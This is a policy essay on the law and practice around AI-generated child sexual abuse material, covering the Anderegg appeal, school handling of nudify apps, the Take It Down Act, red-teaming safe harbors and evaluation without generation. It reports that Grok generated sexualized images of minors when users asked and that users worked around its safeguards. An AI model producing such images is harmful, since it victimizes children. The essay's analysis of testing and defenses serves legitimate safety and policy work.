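The panel relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The government replied that Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet, so the case involved interstate commerce as well as the home. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the panel answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the later decisions narrowing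 *Stanley* all concerned importing, transporting or distributing obscene material. Pfefferkorn had already warned that the commerce argument, if stretched far enough, would "swallow the right to privately possess obscenity". The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material showing adults, but the panel said the decision was based on the privacy of the home.

The government then needed a reason strong enough to override *Stanley*. The Supreme Court had accepted such a reason for photographic CSAM in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), allowing a ban on possession at home to protect the victims and shrink the market. In *Anderegg*, the government argued that virtual images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make real cases harder to prove. The panel found that *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected all these arguments.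 The Supreme Court had left room for proof of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" to child abuse, but the government had largely repeated its 2001 arguments.

This is the part of the decision that the Supreme Court could most easily reject. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the government defended a ban that included non-obscene images, which the First Amendment fully protects. Obscene images have no such protection outside the home, so the government's arguments might be stronger against the narrower right in *Stanley*. The panel considered this difference and decided that a lower court still had to follow the earlier ruling.

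The panel also looked for evidence of indirect harm and found the research inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. This does not show that the images caused the conduct, because people who abuse children may also be more likely to seek out such images. In 2012, the commission wrote that most research did not suggest that viewing the material causes sexual offenses without other risk factors. All the studies the panel cited appeared before realistic AI-generated imagery became widely available, so they provide little evidence about whether it makes abuse more or less likely.

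In practice the decision may protect very few people. Anyone who has an AI-generated image at home either made it or got it from someone else. *Stanley* gives no right to receive obscene material over the internet, and Anderegg still faces a charge for producing his images. If the government can punish people for making an image in private, a right to keep it afterward gives them little protection. Pfefferkorn thought that people who never share what they make might have constitutional protection, and that a free society could not enforce a ban on purely private use in any case. Anderegg's case is a poor test of that view because he is accused of sending images to a child.

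### Should the Supreme Court change the rules?

Lee and another member of the panel, Judge Kolar, added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for more guidance in an appropriate case. They wrote that, according to some experts, the situation Thomas foresaw may now exist. But the evidence they cited mostly concerns how realistic the images have become and how much work they create for investigators. They cited no prosecution that failed because the jury thought a real image might be AI-generated, which was the problem Thomas had in mind.

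The judges also raised an argument that the government had not made. Because a major training dataset contained abuse images, demand for AI-generated images might increase demand for real ones to train on. That would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. The argument is much like Pfefferkorn's about models trained on abuse images. They said the record did not contain enough information to decide it.

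Jankowicz, a campaigner who has been a victim of deepfake sexual abuse, objects to the ruling mainly because of training data. In *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, Jankowicz (2026) writes that Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Jankowicz concludes that real children "were necessarily 'used'" to make AI-generated CSAM, unlike the virtual images the Supreme Court considered in 2002.

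The objection identifies a real gap in the case, but "necessarily" is too strong, because developers can train a model on data without abuse images. Prosecutors would need to show what went into the version a defendant used. LAION-5B had more than five billion entries, so even 3,000 abuse images would be fewer than one in a million. Children whose abuse is in the dataset are still entitled to have it removed. It is less clear whether so small a share makes them victims of every image the model later produces, and the government in *Anderegg* did not ask the court to decide this.

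Jankowicz contrasts the ruling with a lawsuit against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. The plaintiff, an adult whose childhood abuse was filmed, alleges that Grok has generated new abuse images of her. Federal law defines an identifiable minor as someone who is recognizable as an actual person and whose image as a minor was used to make the picture. If the allegation is true and the plaintiff is recognizable, those images fall into a different category from Anderegg's, and the law could cover them without the Supreme Court overturning any precedent.

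Other critics want the Court to revisit its precedents. Lyons, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the justices who decided *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at this scale and that their reasoning should be reconsidered (Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*). Wilder (2024), in *Virtual Vice*, had already called for the decision to be reassessed. Calvert, also at the institute, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law on the obscenity exception (Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*).

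If the Court decided only that *Stanley* does not cover obscene images of minors, the government could prosecute people like Anderegg for possession, and images that are not obscene would stay protected. Overturning *Free Speech Coalition* would be much riskier for other speech, because it could also remove protection from images with serious artistic or political value. In 2024 Pfefferkorn thought the current Court might be willing to overturn that 2002 decision and found the prospect "not exactly comforting".

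The government's ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review *Anderegg* was November 23, 2026, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days and a timely request for rehearing would restart the clock. Earlier in the year, Eddie Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), brought another challenge to section 1466A in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, contesting his conviction over what they describe as a hand-drawn cartoon showing no real or real-looking person. On March 27, Sauer (2026) told the Court in *Waiver* that the government would not respond unless asked. Seaton was convicted of possession with intent to distribute, so his case would not directly settle whether people may keep such images at home.

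California bans AI-generated sexual images of children if they are obscene, while Ohio had no comparable law in 2025, according to Oswalt (2025). Before California passed its law, Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* objected that *Stanley* protects possession at home even when the material is obscene. The Seventh Circuit has since accepted that argument for federal law, but its decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

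## How should schools and AI companies respond to fake sexual images of children?

Since 2023, students have used nudify apps to turn ordinary photos of classmates into fake nudes. These pictures show real, identifiable children, so the constitutional doubts about wholly virtual images mostly don't arise. It is less clear what a school should do when the victim and the culprit are both its students, or how an AI company can check that its own product won't make such pictures. Pfefferkorn wants states to rely less on prosecution when the offender is a child, and Congress to protect companies that test their models.

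### What the Stanford study found

Between June 2024 and February 2025, Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu interviewed 52 people about AI-generated CSAM. They also coded state legislation and used public records requests to get documents from school districts in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington. They published the study in May 2025. That July, Pfefferkorn turned its findings on schools into recommendations in a policy brief, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025).

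Some interviewees had never heard of such an incident, while others thought there were many, with no pattern in who believed what. Pfefferkorn guesses that the truth is somewhere in between and that relatively few schools have handled a known case, though some may be dealing with incidents quietly.

Published counts of school incidents are low. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make fake sexual images, counts nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. One North American case involved more than 60 alleged victims. Yeung, Roesner and Kohno (2026), who interviewed 17 US teachers, mention reports from at least ten American middle and high schools in a single year, in a country with more than 54 million schoolchildren. But these counts leave out unreported incidents, and a student who finds a fake nude of herself has many reasons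 to keep quiet. Surveys of young people can pick up some of those cases. The brief cites two, by the child safety nonprofit Thorn and the Center for Democracy and Technology, as evidence that incidents happen, but calls for better data on how many minors have been depicted.

Most schools were not talking to students about nudify apps. Those that taught about online exploitation often did so only after an incident. It isn't clear that they should start earlier, since students would also learn from the lessons that the apps exist. Just explaining the law wouldn't help much either. In one survey, a large majority of under-18s already knew that making a deepfake nude of another child is illegal, though some children may assume the apps are legal because they have seen them in app stores and social media ads.

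Schools often handled incidents badly. Teachers had no training and administrators had no plan. Some schools were slow to act on a tip, put discipline ahead of helping the victim, or failed to tell the authorities in time. A few interviewees suspected that schools wanted to keep the matter quiet. In Stanford HAI's later interview *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025), Pfefferkorn said that schools' responses "often make it worse for the victims".

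Victims told the researchers that the effects last. They miss school, their grades fall, and they drop activities they used to enjoy. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* that many fear the picture will follow them through life, because a college, an employer or a new friend who finds it won't necessarily know it is fake.

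The study is good evidence that schools make these mistakes, but its sample can't show how often. The 52 interviewees included nine people from nongovernmental organizations, eight from online platforms and eight from groups that train schools, but only two victims and one teacher. No school leader agreed to talk, so most of the evidence about schools came from people outside them. The researchers also picked the districts from news stories, and a school that handles an incident well is less likely to end up in the news.

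### Counseling or prosecution?

The July brief recommends that states clarify whether teachers must report deepfake nudes. In most states, school staff must report suspected sexual abuse, which includes using a child to produce CSAM. But a student who runs a classmate's photo through an app doesn't involve the classmate in making the image, so educators can't tell whether the duty applies. Some schools that didn't report have faced police inquiries and lawsuits. The brief also suggests that states define deepfake nudes as cyberbullying. Nearly every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy, so this change would make schools prepare for deepfake nudes without creating a new system.

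The most disputed recommendation is that children who make these images should not face the same consequences as adults. Pfefferkorn points out that the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries, and that children don't fully understand the harm they do. Some think the pictures are funny, some are bullying someone, and others make images of many classmates or use them for extortion. Pfefferkorn wants states to consult psychologists, educators and victims' advocates before extending criminal penalties to minors. A few states already require counseling or an educational program for young or first-time offenders.

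Some interviewees rejected the idea that the teenagers responsible are just kids making bad decisions. One legislative interviewee supported criminal punishment, citing what they called the adult nature of the crime. There is a reasonable case for this view. The victim suffers the same harm whatever the offender's age, and if most teenagers know the conduct is illegal, ignorance is a poor excuse. A school can suspend a student but can't search a phone to find out how many pictures there are or who has them.

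Students' motives vary, which is a better argument for discretion than for ruling out prosecution. A student who makes one picture as a joke and deletes it needs a different response from one who extorts several classmates, and Pfefferkorn's proposal allows for both. The proposal is weaker on evidence, because the brief doesn't compare what happens after counseling with what happens after prosecution. Criminal charges appear to be rare, so there may be little to compare.

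Most state legislators had not considered the question, and several admitted they hadn't really had child offenders in mind. The legislators were trying to help prosecutors who couldn't bring charges over morphed images, which federal law had long covered but some state laws had not. By late 2026, most states banned making and distributing AI-generated CSAM, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT.

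### Removing the pictures and banning the apps

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It covers images of adults and children but does not punish making or possessing them. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these requirements and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, according to Newsroom America. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims where to complain if a platform misses the deadline.

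Quick removal addresses the fear that victims described most often, but it can't delete copies that classmates have already saved, and each new fake of the same person requires a new request. Pfefferkorn also worries that people will use the system against lawful material. When President Trump signed the law, he said he planned to use it himself, and he didn't limit the remark to sexual images. Platforms have an incentive to remove too much, just as they have an incentive to report too much to the CyberTipline. Pfefferkorn wants them to publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant and why they refuse the rest.

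Some states have banned the tools instead. Texas bans AI systems developed or distributed with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee bans tools designed for that purpose. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions under such laws, and intent will be hard to prove if investigators find a model but no prompts or filenames that reveal its purpose. Minnesota's law avoids this difficulty because it depends on what a service does. It prohibits anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, unless doing so takes substantial skill from the user.

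xAI sued in July 2026 to block the Minnesota law. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, dislikes both the company and the apps but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad". The technical evidence gives this objection some support. Nudify apps rely on editing operations that are harmless on their own and common in ordinary photo software, Mai and colleagues explain, so it is hard to define the banned function without catching general-purpose editors. But a narrow law could miss much of the problem. In one audit they cite, 70% of 155 face-swapping services complied with requests to make nude images, and many tools that people use this way don't advertise it.

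### Grok and the lawsuits against xAI

Pfefferkorn used to contrast nudify apps with large AI companies, which generally try to avoid such scandals. On Christmas Eve 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and video. Users of his social network, X, soon asked it to strip women and children down to bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. Reuters counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes, and about one in five succeeded. The output included sexualized pictures of minors, which apparently violated xAI's rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

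Musk at first responded with laughing emojis, and the companies took weeks to get the problem under control. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In a *New York Times* essay that January, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, Pfefferkorn noted that xAI had acted much faster the previous summer, when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Pfefferkorn also acknowledged that many of the images might not be illegal. A picture of a child in a bikini can be degrading without meeting the legal definition of CSAM.

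Several groups of plaintiffs are suing AI companies. They include three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom says abusers used photos from her yearbook and a homecoming dance. Another girl alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo taken when she was 11, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). Her class action is also against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, and alleges that it released a model without adequate safeguards. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI trained Grok on abusive images that Grok itself had generated (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

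On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Chen (2026) reported in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* that the states are relying on consumer protection law and allege that the company misled the public about its products' safety. This may be easier to prove than a CSAM offense, because the states can argue that the safety claims were false without showing that each picture was illegal.

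SpaceX blames users, saying that they broke its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it promptly tightened those safeguards (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, its first suit against a user. X's reports to NCMEC have also led to some arrests, Masnick notes. But NCMEC says that more than 90% of xAI's reports are useless because they lack key information. Companies that want the police to deal with their users should at least tell them who and where those users are.

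Federal prosecutors could in principle charge the company, but Pfefferkorn doubts they will. The government has rarely, if ever, publicly enforced the CSAM statutes against platforms, and it has recently moved many child exploitation investigators to immigration work.

### Should the law protect people who test AI models?

Companies find dangerous behavior in their models by red teaming, which means acting like a malicious user to see what the model will do. Doing this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be a crime, since the law has no general exception for good intentions. A tester who types the prompt is asking for child pornography, and if the model generates it, the tester possesses it.

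The May 2025 study found that this risk was limiting red teaming at mainstream AI companies (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and their employers feared both prosecution and bad publicity. The researchers couldn't get interviews with firms that sell red-teaming services, so they may have missed some testing. Even Thorn, which exists to protect children, would do more testing if there weren't "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky", according to David Rust-Smith, an engineer there (Mithani 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

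Pfefferkorn proposes a safe harbor, a short federal law that would protect good-faith testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute, as it did for security researchers under the main anti-hacking statute in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. Private agreements between the department and individual companies wouldn't work for a whole industry. Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its own law, but the stricter federal law still applies there.

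People who want abuse images could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors. That would keep out strangers but not a malicious employee. It would also exclude independent academics, who have less reason than a company to keep embarrassing results quiet. A legislature could also deny protection to tests that use pictures of real children. Mai and colleagues warn that generating a new image can itself victimize someone again.

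In Congress, Pfefferkorn has encountered the objection that a safe harbor would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, supports changing the law but expresses doubt that xAI has much interest in a safer model.

Grok is an awkward example for Pfefferkorn's argument, because xAI didn't need a safe harbor to learn that it had a problem. A tester could have checked whether Grok would undress a consenting adult colleague without making any image of a child, and a block on undressing real people would have protected children too. xAI workers had also been seeing requests for AI-generated CSAM for months, according to a Business Insider story that Pfefferkorn discussed with Hendrix. The proposal would help companies that want to test but are afraid to, and it would make fear of prosecution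 a less convincing excuse for the others, but it wouldn't make any company test. Pfefferkorn told PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that the solution may not be "as easy as the headline suggests".

### Testing without making the images

If developers could test models without producing anything illegal, they would have less need for an exemption. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in to study whether removing children from the training data stops a model from combining them with something else. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results from similar work, a model could still produce a child wearing glasses after automatic filtering had removed about 94% of the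 images of children. This suggests that filtering the data isn't enough, but nobody knows how closely results for glasses predict results for abuse.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to assess add-ons for image models without producing any images. These add-ons are small files, shared online, that specialize an existing model. The method feeds random noise into the model with an add-on attached, records the activity inside the network and stops before a picture appears. A classifier then compares this activity with that of add-ons whose purpose is already known. Organizations with legal authority to hold the abusive add-ons kept control of them throughout.

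The method identified every add-on specialized for CSAM across three image models, but it was tested on only 18 of these for one model, 34 for another and 74 for the third. A method that misses 15% of such add-ons would still catch all 18 about one time in 20. The method also wrongly flagged some harmless add-ons, fewer than 1% for two of the models and 4.2% for the third. Users of one hosting platform train hundreds of thousands of add-ons in a month. At a 4.2% error rate, every 100,000 harmless add-ons would produce about 4,200 false alarms, so people would need to check the results, as with Amazon's hash matches.

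This method detects whether an add-on was trained on abusive material, which is useful to websites that host other people's add-ons. It doesn't replace the testing Pfefferkorn wants to protect, because a company like xAI needs to know whether a determined user can get a general-purpose model to produce such material. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach could work on models that nobody has specialized.

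Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government approve organizations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images of adults. Government approval guards against impostors better than Pfefferkorn's employment rule and could include independent researchers, but a company would have to wait for it. The same act bans image generators made for producing CSAM. In Germany, researchers and developers may be criminally liable for what a model generates, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026). In November 2026, the United States still had no federal exemption for testing, and the British one was not yet operating.
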